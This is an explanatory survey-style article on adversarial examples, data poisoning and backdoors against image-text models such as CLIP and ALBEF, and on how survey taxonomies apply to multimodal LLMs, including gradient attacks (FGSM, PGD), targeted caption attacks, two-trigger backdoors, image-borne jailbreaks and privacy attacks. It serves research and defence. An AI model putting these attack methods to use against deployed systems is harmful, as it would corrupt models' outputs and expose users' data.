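# Attacks on and defences of image-text models before large language models, and how their categories apply to multimodal large language models

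## How image-text models work and what an attacker can change

An image-text model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together, or relates one to the other, without a large language model (LLM) at its core. Different models write captions, answer questions about a photograph, or search a collection of pictures for one that fits a description. Researchers have studied attacks on these models, and defences against them, for years. In one family of attacks, an attacker alters an input, usually slightly, to make the model err. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In another family, called poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

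Multimodal LLMs, which are large language models that also take images and sometimes audio or video, came later. Most contain an image network already trained for another purpose, often as half of an image-text model. This reuse is the main reason to think the older attacks and defences still matter, and how much they matter depends largely on which parts the two kinds of model share. We can compare the designs by following one input through each, a photograph of a red bus at a stop with the question "What colour is the bus?"

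### Models built on a fixed image network

For several years the usual way to build a captioner or a question-answering model was to take an existing image network, leave it unchanged, and train a smaller network on top of it. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) used an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things in a picture and names them. The detector was trained on about 98,000 images in which people had marked objects and their attributes. Given the bus photograph, it proposes many boxes and keeps those with a high enough confidence score for some object, here the bus and perhaps a wheel, a road sign or a waiting passenger. For each box, it passes on a list of 2,048 numbers that summarises the region, without the name. Such a list is called an embedding, and the part of a model that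 turns an image or a text into one is called an encoder.

A small recurrent network processes the question separately, word by word, and produces one embedding for the whole question. The model then gives each box a weight that depends on both the box and the question, so for a question about the bus, the bus should get most of the weight. It averages the box embeddings by those weights, combines the average with the question's embedding, and scores every entry on a fixed list of candidate answers. The correct answer, "red", should score highest. The system won the 2017 VQA Challenge, a competition in visual question answering, with 70.3% accuracy. The captioner from the same paper uses the same boxes but recomputes the weights for each word it writes, using the unfinished caption in place of the question.

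*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) reports that most question-answering models still worked this way in 2021, often with box embeddings that other people had computed in advance. The paper notes that all visual information passes through a detector that was not trained to register the attacker's patch. The patch may therefore leave no trace in the embeddings, in which case later parts of the model can't react to it. The paper studies patches planted during training, but any change to the picture has an effect only if it changes which boxes the detector keeps or the embeddings of those boxes. The answer list also limits the attacker, because the model can only be wrong by picking another entry. However, an attacker can download and study a detector that everybody uses.

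### Fused models

A fused model encodes the image and text separately, then combines their embeddings in a further network before it answers. The best-known example, ALBEF (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Align before Fuse*), works without a detector. Its image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and produces an embedding for each square, plus one for the whole picture. The final training used images of 384 by 384 pixels, and at that resolution the bus photograph becomes 576 squares. A six-layer text encoder also produces embeddings for the question.

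Both sets of embeddings then enter a third network, also of six layers, where every word gathers information from the squares most relevant to it. This operation is called cross-attention. The embedding for "bus" can in this way absorb something from the red squares in the middle of the picture. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, who use the label "fused" for ALBEF and a similar model called TCL, write the result as

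$$e_m = E_m\big(E_i(x_i),\,E_t(x_t)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the image, $x_t$ the text, $E_i$ and $E_t$ the two separate encoders and $E_m$ the network that fuses them. A decoder turns the fused embedding into words. It could in principle write anything, but Li and colleagues restricted it to 3,192 candidate answers so as to compare it fairly with older systems. So "red" still comes off a list. The larger version of ALBEF, trained on some 14 million images, reached about 76% on the question-answering benchmark.

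An attacker can interfere with a fused model in more than one place, because some tasks use the separate embeddings as well as the fused one. To find the caption that fits a picture, ALBEF first makes a shortlist by comparing the separate embeddings, which is quick, and then uses the fusion network to rank the shortlisted captions. An error at either stage can prevent it from returning the right caption.

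### Aligned models and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, with no fusion network, and the two encoders produce embeddings that can be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues call this an aligned model. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

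Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet by contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of other pairs apart. Training proceeds in batches. With $N$ pairs in a batch, the model computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$, which gives a table of $N \times N$ numbers whose diagonal holds the true pairs. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

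$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. Training adjusts the temperature $\tau$ along with the rest of the model. Every similarity is multiplied by $1/\tau$, which is capped at 100. One of ALBEF's three training tasks uses nearly the same loss, but compares each item with a running store of 65,536 recent embeddings. The other two are filling in missing words with the help of the picture and deciding whether a picture and a caption belong together.

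CLIP has no input for the question about the bus, so somebody has to turn the possible answers into captions, such as "a photo of a red bus" and "a photo of a blue bus". The answer is the caption that lies closest to the picture. The same method lets CLIP classify images into any set of categories without training on labelled examples of them, so it is called zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues used sentences of the form "A photo of a {label}." to turn the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into captions. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

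Some invented figures show how the last step works. Suppose the photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a bus" and 0.23 to "a photo of a tram". Multiplied by the scale of 100, these become 28 and 23, and the probability of "bus" is

$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{23}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 99.3\%$$

Suppose an attacker alters the picture so that the two similarities swap. "Bus" drops to 0.7%, although the picture's position has moved very little. Even a shift of just over 0.025 in each similarity would have put "tram" ahead.

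The scale does not affect the point at which the order of the labels changes. Without it, the same similarities would give "bus" 51.2% instead of 99.3%. But the scale makes the probability a poor guide to how near the boundary is, since 99.3% looks safe and here rests on a similarity gap of 0.05. The probabilities also add up to one over the supplied captions, so the model still ranks one caption first when none of them fits the picture.

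### Multimodal LLMs

CLIP's image encoder had a second career inside language models. LLaVA, an early open multimodal LLM from 2023, shows the arrangement in its simplest form. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took the image encoder from CLIP and an existing language model called Vicuna, and joined them with a connector, in this case a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

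Here $Z_v$ is the set of embeddings that CLIP's encoder produces for the parts of the picture, and $H_v$ is the same embeddings converted to the size that the language model uses for words. The bus photograph thus becomes a sequence of pseudo-words, which go into the language model alongside the words of the question. The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the picture, the question and the reply so far. The reply isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, so it can be "red" or "The bus is red, and the number on the front is 42".

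Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the matrix and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. They never changed the encoder. Anyone who downloads CLIP therefore has an exact copy of the part of LLaVA that processes pixels, and can use it to work out changes to an image without using the language model. Other systems use more elaborate connectors. Many now also continue training the encoder, so an attacker's copy may be less exact.

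A multimodal large language model differs from a fused model in two ways. It outputs free-form text, so an attacker can try to make it produce a chosen sentence rather than just a wrong label, as with a classifier. It also receives the image in the same input sequence as the user's instructions, and its developers trained it to follow instructions.

In a fifth design, the native multimodal model, a single network learns from images and text from the start instead of relying on a borrowed encoder. The term is used loosely. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) applies it to a whole family of Google models, but only the 12-billion-parameter member has no image encoder. According to Google, that model passes raw squares of the image through lightweight linear layers straight into the language model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has an encoder trained from scratch together with the rest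 of the network.

It is not yet clear whether these designs will displace the borrowed encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, extrapolate from smaller models that encoder-free models catch up at roughly 10²² training operations, about a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. But Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained models with up to 2.9 × 10²² operations and found that the encoder-free ones were still worse at answering questions about images, especially images containing text or charts. They also found that an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one. The two studies measured different things on different architectures, so their results do not flatly contradict each other.

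Chen and colleagues observed that the early layers of an encoder-free model take over the encoder's work, which may be the more useful finding for an attacker. These layers still turn pixels into embeddings, so there is no obvious reason why small changes to the pixels should stop mattering. The attacker no longer has a separate public copy of the encoder, however, unless the developer publishes the entire model, as Google does with Gemma 4.

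### When the attacker acts, on what, and with what knowledge

Any of these designs can be attacked during training or during use, and attackers who act during training differ widely in what they control. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, assume an attacker who can add a small number of image-caption pairs to data that a developer collects from the web, but who has no control over what happens afterwards. The attacker in Walmer and colleagues' study trains the whole question-answering model, except for the detector, which comes from a trusted source, and then gives the model to the victim. An attacker who acts during use can change only the model's inputs. This attacker need not be the person asking the question, and may be someone who put the picture on a web page.

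Next is the matter of what the attacker can alter: the image, the text, both, or the training data. Images attract by far the most attention. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulated 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, of which 58 involved images or video. (They sort attacks by the attacker's goal in the first place, which is one of several competing schemes.)

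Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full access, including the weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. A grey-box attacker has access to part of the model, typically the image encoder. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, and must either send many queries or use a transfer attack, which is computed on another model in the hope that it also works on the target. Of the 65 studies, Jain and colleagues count 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, 4 as grey-box and 9 as mixed.

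I would not lean hard on the line between grey and black.

Jain and colleagues list one 2023 work by Zhao and colleagues under both headings. An attacker who correctly guesses that a closed product contains a public encoder has in effect moved from one heading's category to the other's.

Jain and colleagues also give the general form of an attack during use. Let $F$ be the model with weights $\theta$, let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the inputs, one for each modality (a kind of input, such as image or text), and let $\delta_i$ be the change to input $i$. The attacker looks for

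$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} L\big(F(X_1+\delta_1,\dots,X_n+\delta_n;\theta),\,Y_{\text{true}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{for every } i$$

where $L$ measures how far the output is from the correct one, $Y_{\text{true}}$. This is the untargeted version, in which any error will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an output $Y_{\text{target}}$ and minimises the distance to that instead. Each modality has its own perturbation budget $\varepsilon_i$, the largest change the attacker may make, and the subscript $p$ fixes how to measure the change. For images the usual choice is $p=\infty$, which caps the change to each pixel value separately.

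Zhang and colleagues, for example, set the image budget at 2/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value may change by at most 2. Their text budget was one token. For text, the plus sign in the formula means replacing one word with another. CLIP produces only embeddings and has no "correct output" to move away from, so Zhang and colleagues maximised the distance between the embeddings before and after the change.

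A budget of this kind is a convenient but incomplete substitute for a human judgement that the altered input still looks the same and should get the same answer. Holding a sheet of paper with a misleading word on it beside the bus exceeds any pixel budget, yet a person would still see a red bus. Poisoning needs a different budget, counted in training examples. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of the data or less in many of their experiments.

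### Counting successes

Three figures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked inputs, and attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but only 200 after an attack on the images. Clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 20%. The attack success rate is 75% when measured on the 800 questions the model originally answered correctly, and 80% when every wrong answer out of the 1,000 counts. If the attacker wanted the answer "wallet" and got it 50 times, the success rate of that targeted attack is 5%, although robust accuracy is still 20%.

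Published success rates differ in at least as many ways. Walmer and colleagues count a backdoor as successful when the model gives the planted answer, excluding questions for which any of ten human annotators had given that answer. Carlini and Terzis report a 40% success rate for three poisoned examples among three million, which is a percentage of models. They trained 32 models and counted how many misclassified the chosen picture. In caption search, the rate depends on how many of the top results are considered. One of Zhang and colleagues' image attacks on ALBEF has a success rate of 59.2% when only the first caption counts and 42.7% when the first ten do.

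Robust accuracy is also limited because it always refers to a particular attack and budget. A high figure may mean that the model is hard to fool or that the attack was weak. Testing with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, often shows which. Multimodal LLMs add another difficulty because there is no list of answers to check their free-form replies against. A person or another model has to judge whether a reply is wrong or just worded differently, so the success rate depends partly on the judge.

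## How surveys classify attacks and defences

Some surveys group attacks by technique, and others by the attacker's goal or by the part of the model that fails. The choice matters for comparing older models with multimodal LLMs because it determines whether an attack on CLIP and a closely related attack on LLaVA appear under the same heading.

Three attacks illustrate the differences. In the first, from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker makes small changes to an image and its text, computing them together so that they reinforce each other. The second, Walmer and colleagues' backdoor, is triggered only when the picture contains a patch and the question contains a chosen word. In the third, which requires no computation, someone writes a false label on an object and the model identifies the object as whatever the label says.

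### Five ways to sort

*A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that a safe system should have: robustness, alignment, monitoring and controllability. Robustness covers both unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks. Alignment covers jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse) and the training meant to prevent them. Monitoring means detecting anomalies and checking that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and controllability covers explanation, fairness and privacy. Attacks are only a small part of this list, which is written from a designer's point of view.

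*Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) is a survey for engineers who deploy open models, and it sorts attacks by method. Optimisation attacks search for a small input change that causes an error. Poisoning and backdoor attacks corrupt the training data. Membership inference determines whether a known example was in the training data, while model inversion reconstructs training examples that the attacker has never seen. Cross-modal attacks change one modality to affect how the model processes another. The survey also includes a grid of attacked and affected modalities, which makes gaps in the research easy to find. For example, Kapoor and colleagues found no notable work on membership inference or model inversion for video.

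Jain and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's main goal. Integrity attacks make the model give wrong outputs, safety attacks make it produce prohibited content, and control attacks make it follow the attacker's instructions or misuse its tools. Their fourth family, attacks on training-time reliability, consists of poisoning and backdoors. This family reflects when the attack happens more than its goal, since people who poison a model do so to get wrong, prohibited or attacker-directed output later.

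Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research), follow the movement of information. Three flows concern the model itself: prediction, from input to output; learning, from training data into the model; and reverse extraction, from outputs back to the training data. The other three connect the model to its surroundings, through an agent's actions, exchanges between agents, and memory. To describe the damage, they borrow a formula from telecommunications, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

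$$C = B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

In the original formula, $C$ is the most information a channel can carry reliably, $B$ is its bandwidth, $S$ is the signal power and $N$ is the noise power. In the adapted version, $S$ is the relevant meaning the model can extract from an input, $N$ is whatever interferes with it, and $B$ is the range of actions and exchanges the surrounding system permits.

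*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies threats by how they change when a model takes several modalities instead of one. In compromised modality integration, damage enters through a single modality and spreads. In modality misalignment, an attacker breaks the correspondence between image and text embeddings. In fused safety risks, inputs that are harmless separately do harm in combination. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by modality alone, which is simpler but puts an attack that needs two modalities in two categories.

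### The three attacks in each scheme

| Scheme | Joint image-text change | Two-trigger backdoor | False label on an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: desired property | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness |
| Kapoor and colleagues: method | Optimisation | Poisoning or backdoor | Cross-modal, at best |
| Jain and colleagues: goal | Integrity | Training-time reliability | Integrity, safety or control, depending on the words |
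| Sun and colleagues: information flow | Prediction, through added noise | Learning, through a planted signal | Prediction, through a distorted signal |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues: interaction of modalities | Misalignment, most nearly | Fused risk | Compromised single modality |

Some of these placements come from the surveys. Zhao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both discuss the joint attack by name, and Li, Zhao and colleagues use Walmer and colleagues' backdoor to illustrate a fused risk. Others come from applying a survey's definitions to an attack that it does not cover. Zhao and colleagues, for example, define robustness to attack as resilience to any deliberately crafted threat. This definition covers the backdoor, the false label and the joint change, so their scheme does not separate the three.

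Every scheme has a place for attacks that change image and text together, but several don't show that the changes are coordinated. Each cell of the grid in Kapoor and colleagues' survey has one attacking modality, so a joint attack would have to appear in two cells, exactly like an attack that works through either modality alone. Zhao and colleagues include the coordination in their description, where they report that separate attacks on each modality often fail. Sun and colleagues go further and test coordinated and uncoordinated changes as two different attacks.

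This loss is more serious for the backdoor, which is hard to find because it needs both triggers. If a defender tests suspicious pictures and suspicious questions separately, the model behaves normally. Only Li, Zhao and colleagues have a category defined by such a combination. They classify most single-trigger backdoors as misalignment instead. The drawback is that their scheme mixes attacks on training with attacks during use. Their targeted misalignment category includes both altered images and poisoned datasets, although uploading a picture to a chatbot requires very different access from changing its training data.

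The false written label is the hardest attack to classify. Kapoor and colleagues define an optimisation attack as a search for the smallest change that works, but a written label is large, legible and needs no search. It isn't poisoning either, because it leaves the training data unchanged. That leaves the cross-modal category, which is barely distinct from the others, since Kapoor and colleagues describe most of their cross-modal examples under optimisation or poisoning.

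Jain and colleagues classify attacks by goal, which puts attacks that use written words in several categories. A misleading word that produces a wrong description is an integrity attack, a prohibited request rendered as a picture is a safety attack, and a command placed in an image is a control attack. Even within the integrity family, the survey lists one study of written words under signal perturbations and another under discrete triggers, next to adversarial patches. Their survey also classifies attacks by underlying weakness, which groups some of these attacks together because it traces written words in both integrity and safety attacks to the way models process text inside images.

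Sun and colleagues classify attacks that use written words as structure-based, separating them from pixel noise, because the attacker rearranges the input's meaning without adding noise. The distinction is useful, but their definitions don't quite support it. They measure signal by how far an input's embedding points towards the right concept, so a pixel change that moves the bus photograph's embedding away from "bus" reduces the signal just as a false label does. The two attacks differ in how the attacker makes the change and whether a person can read it.

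An attack's category can also change between versions of a single scheme. *Rethinking the Safety Landscape for Foundation Models*, a shorter 2025 workshop paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues, cites FigStep, an attack that puts prohibited requests into pictures as text, under both compromised integration and fused risks. The summary table of their 2026 survey lists it only under compromised integration. Either placement is defensible, because the attacker puts the request in the picture but uses an innocent-looking text prompt to get the model to act on it.

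### From class of attack to choice of defence

Surveys also sort defences in different ways. Kapoor and colleagues sort them by whether they clean the training data, change the training itself, or check inputs and outputs during use. Jain and colleagues match defences to their own attack families. Sun and colleagues claim that sorting by noise, signal and bandwidth narrows the search for a good defence, and they run experiments to support this.

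Sun and colleagues class coordinated changes to image and text as noise. The best defence they tried against these changes combined JPEG compression for the image with a grammar checker for the text, and it raised retrieval accuracy from 6.6% to about 50%. Their tests on poisoned data for text-to-image models give the scheme less support. A detector that compares image features found every example produced by one poisoning method, Nightshade, but only 26% of those carrying a backdoor trigger. Both attacks belong to the learning flow, and Sun and colleagues describe detection in both cases as restoring signal, so a defender who knew only the class of attack would not have known which detector to use.

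Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that limiting what a system may do is better than making the model harder to fool. They reinterpret $C$ as the rate at which an attacker can cause harm and $S/N$ as the strength of the attack. If $S/N$ is 1,000, halving it reduces $C$ from about $9.97B$ to $8.97B$, a cut of 10%, whereas halving the bandwidth $B$ cuts $C$ by half. The stronger the attack, the smaller the percentage cut from halving $S/N$. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the logarithm in the formula, which they present as an interpretive abstraction, not as something they measured in a model. The argument also barely applies to an image-text model such as CLIP, which returns similarities and takes no actions, so there is almost no bandwidth to restrict unless it is part of a larger system.

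In their workshop paper, Li, Zhao and colleagues instead examine the assumptions behind defences. Many defences for single-modality models assume the defender knows which input is under attack. With several modalities, the defender may not know which ones are compromised, or how many. Protecting each modality separately can disturb the match between image and text embeddings, and an attack on that match may be visible only inside the model. The partial recovery in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where each modality had its own cleaning method, fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because the experiment had no joint cleaning method for comparison.

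A larger difficulty is that single-modality models differ from multimodal LLMs in two ways at once, the number of modalities and the presence of an LLM. Earlier image-text models had several modalities but no LLM, and they already had some of the problems that Li, Zhao and colleagues call emerging. Their example of a fused risk is an attack on question-answering models from 2021. Jailbreaks, however, depend on a model that has learned to refuse requests, and adding a second modality does not by itself teach a model to refuse.

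### What the counts cover

Of the 65 published works that Jain and colleagues sort into their four families, 20 target integrity, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 training-time reliability. These add up to 66 because one work, which uses poisoned training data to plant a jailbreak, counts under both safety and training-time reliability. Only 9 works involve audio, and 7 use no visual input.

Safety and control together account for 35 works, more than half the total. These goals only make sense for a model that refuses some requests or follows instructions, which CLIP does not do. Some of the safety attacks still adjust pixels by the same kind of optimisation that researchers had long used to make image classifiers err, so the count does not show that most current attacks use new methods.

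The selection of works encourages the same mistake. Jain and colleagues include only attacks evaluated on multimodal models with a language model at their core, and explicitly exclude perception models that do not follow instructions. Their references omit Zhang and colleagues' joint attack, Walmer and colleagues' backdoor, and Carlini and Terzis's poisoning of contrastive models. However, Jain and colleagues apply the rule unevenly, since their table includes a 2018 attack on speech-to-text systems and one on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which extend CLIP's idea of a shared embedding space to sound and other inputs.

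Jain and colleagues do not apply this filter to defences. The four methods they describe for detecting or removing poisoned data and backdoors date from 2018 and 2019, and Li, Zhao and colleagues list all four among the established tools of single-modality learning. Jain and colleagues' survey therefore sets attacks on multimodal LLMs against defences developed for simpler models, and covers little of the work that came between them. Sun and colleagues' catalogue of 73 attacks is a better starting point for comparing generations of models, because it covers attacks on both CLIP-style encoders and LLMs and records which kind of model each attack targets.

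### Privacy attacks

The surveys differ even more in where they place privacy. Zhao and colleagues put it under controllability, Kapoor and colleagues give it two of their categories, Sun and colleagues put it under reverse extraction, and Jain and colleagues leave most of it out. In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to learn about the training data, and the model can still answer correctly throughout.

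In membership inference, the attacker has an example and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, learning that someone's record belongs to a database of patients with a particular disease reveals that person's health. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together, so a pair from the training data tends to have a higher cosine similarity than a comparable pair that the model never saw. Sun and colleagues describe an attack by Ko and colleagues that queries a model with images and captions and uses this similarity to infer membership. High similarity is an imperfect sign of membership, because a clear photograph with an accurate caption can score highly without having been in the training data.

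Another attack in their catalogue, EncoderMI, needs only the image encoder. The attacker makes several altered versions of one picture, for instance by cropping it, and measures how similar their embeddings are. High similarity suggests that the encoder was trained on the picture.

Identity inference tests whether a model was trained on pictures of a particular person, rather than on a particular file. Kapoor and colleagues describe work by Hintersdorf and colleagues, who give a model photographs of someone and text containing possible names, then use zero-shot classification with the names as labels. A face does not reveal its owner's name, so if the model repeatedly picks the right one from a long list, it has very probably learned it from captioned photographs of that person. The attacker does not need any of the training photographs, so this is a more practical way for people to check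 whether their own pictures are in a dataset, but it can also be used to investigate others.

Sun and colleagues found no comprehensive defence against such extraction. Removing duplicates from the training data and varying the training images help somewhat. Differential privacy is a stronger option, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the model. Sun and colleagues consider it impractical for large multimodal models, but Zhao and colleagues describe a version for CLIP. The usual method adds noise after computing each example's separate contribution to the loss. CLIP's loss compares each image-text pair with the others in its batch, so no contribution is fully separate, and the adapted method adds noise to the batch as a whole.

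Multimodal LLMs that act as agents also put their users' private information at risk. Jain and colleagues list an attack by Liao and colleagues in which web-browsing agents leaked specific personal details at rates of up to 70%. These details need not have been in the agent's training data, so removing duplicates from that data or adding noise during training would not protect them.

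## Small changes to the image

An attacker who has a model's weights can work out the direction in which a small change to each pixel does the most damage, using the same kind of gradient calculation that developers use to train the model. Researchers developed this method on image classifiers and then applied it to captioners, question-answering models and CLIP-style encoders. The search procedure stayed much the same, but they had to change the loss, which is the quantity the attacker tries to raise or lower.

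### Computing a perturbation

Training a model involves calculating the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. An attacker holds the weights fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixel values instead. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has three colour values per pixel, so this gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers.

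With a budget of ε = 2/255, a red value of 120 can stay the same or change to 118, 119, 121 or 122. With five options for each of 150,528 values, the number of permitted images has more than 100,000 digits, which is too many to try. The gradient makes this search unnecessary because it gives a useful direction of change for every value at once.

The simplest attack takes one step in that direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

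$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct label and $\delta$ the perturbation. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every colour value moves by the full budget, up if that raises the loss and down if not.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that this works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose part of the network multiplies each colour value by a weight, either $m$ or $-m$, and sums the results. Moving every value by 2/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 150,528 × 2/255 × $m$, or about 1,180$m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only about 3$m$.

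The argument assumes that a network behaves roughly like such a sum near the image. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict that assumption, since the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The sum is probably only a rough guide to why the attack works.

A single step also makes poor use of the budget. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) cites error rates of around 63 to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 32 levels out of 255, so a budget sixteen times larger made little difference. One likely reason is that the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, so a long step can overshoot.

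Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Suppose the budget is two levels, each step is one level, and the red value starts at 120. Two upward steps take it to 122. A third would take it to 123, so the projection returns it to 122. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have changed, the value falls to 121. In a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for the chosen output.

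*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this search to train models on the perturbed images it produces. Attacks published in 2026 still use PGD, although most of the models that researchers first tried it on have fallen out of use.

### From a label to a caption

A classifier's loss involves one label. A captioner produces a sequence of words, and several different captions can be correct for the same picture. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this in an attack called Show-and-Fool. Their main target was Show-and-Tell, a captioner in which an image network passes a summary of the picture to a recurrent network that writes the caption. The attacker picks a complete caption $S$ and minimises

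$$L_{\text{caption}}=-\sum_{t}\log P\big(S_t\mid x+\delta,\,S_1,\dots,S_{t-1}\big)$$

For each position $t$, the attacker supplies the earlier words of the chosen caption and raises the probability of the next one. The version used for the main results compares the words' raw scores and stops optimizing a position once the chosen word leads by a set margin, so the optimization focuses on the remaining positions. The attack adds the squared size of the perturbation to the loss rather than capping it, and searches over the relative weight of the two terms for a small perturbation that still succeeds.

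The captioner produced the chosen caption word for word for 95.8% of 1,000 test images. For example, it captioned a picture of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". If spread evenly over the values of a 299 by 299 image, the input size of this image network, the average perturbation would change each value by about half a level out of 255. The chosen captions were ones the model had already written for other pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that attackers can obtain any sentence they choose.

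An attacker may only care that certain words appear in the caption. The loss then finds the position where each keyword is closest to becoming the top-scoring word and pushes it there. Two keywords, such as "dog" and "cat", can both be strong candidates for the same position, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues added a rule that closes a position to other keywords once one has taken it. Success rates were 97.1% for one keyword, 97.5% for two and 96.0% for three. The model captioned one altered picture of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

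Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, aimed to make a captioner produce chosen words at chosen positions and fill in the rest itself. This meant maximising the summed probability of every possible way of filling the gaps. That sum has too many terms to compute, so they kept only the three most likely words for each gap.

### Why a captioner is harder to attack than its image network

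Fooling the image network does not reliably change the caption to match. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 800 ImageNet pictures with two standard attacks on classifiers, both of which made the image network assign the chosen label every time. They then gave the altered pictures to the captioner and counted a success if the caption contained any word from the chosen label or from the broader categories up to five levels above it, so "food" would count for broccoli. Even by this generous standard, the two attacks succeeded only 34.5% and 22.4% of the time, and their perturbations were larger than Show-and-Fool's.

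The main reason is that the captioner takes its summary of the image from a hidden layer, before the network assigns a class, so it never receives the label. An attack on the label only has to move that summary across one class boundary, which can leave much of the original content intact. The words of a caption also depend on one another, so the attacker has to influence a series of word choices.

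Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the hidden layer instead. They trained a generator to produce perturbations that make the hidden features of one picture resemble those of another, without using any information about the part of the captioner that writes the text. Show-and-Tell then gave exactly the other picture's caption in 31.9% of cases at the smallest perturbation limit (roughly 6 levels out of 255) and 64.1% at the largest (roughly 38 levels). These perturbations were much larger than those Show-and-Fool needed, but the results showed that an attacker who knows only the image network can control a caption if the attack targets the features that the next network uses.

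### Localisation, attention and the question

*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether locating objects first, or weighting parts of the image by relevance, protects a model from attack. Earlier work gave some reason to hope so, since it had found that images altered to fool classifiers did not fool object detectors. The tests used full access to the models, including gradients through the locating and weighting steps.

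Their first target, DenseCap, draws boxes around regions of an image and captions each one. Minimising the loss pushed every box towards the same chosen caption while keeping the boxes in place. In one altered picture, DenseCap still drew its boxes correctly around some plates but captioned them "a window on a building". All but 17 of 5,000 attacks succeeded, meaning that at least one of the top five captions roughly matched the chosen one. When the top caption had to match word for word, the success rate was above 50% for three of the five chosen captions.

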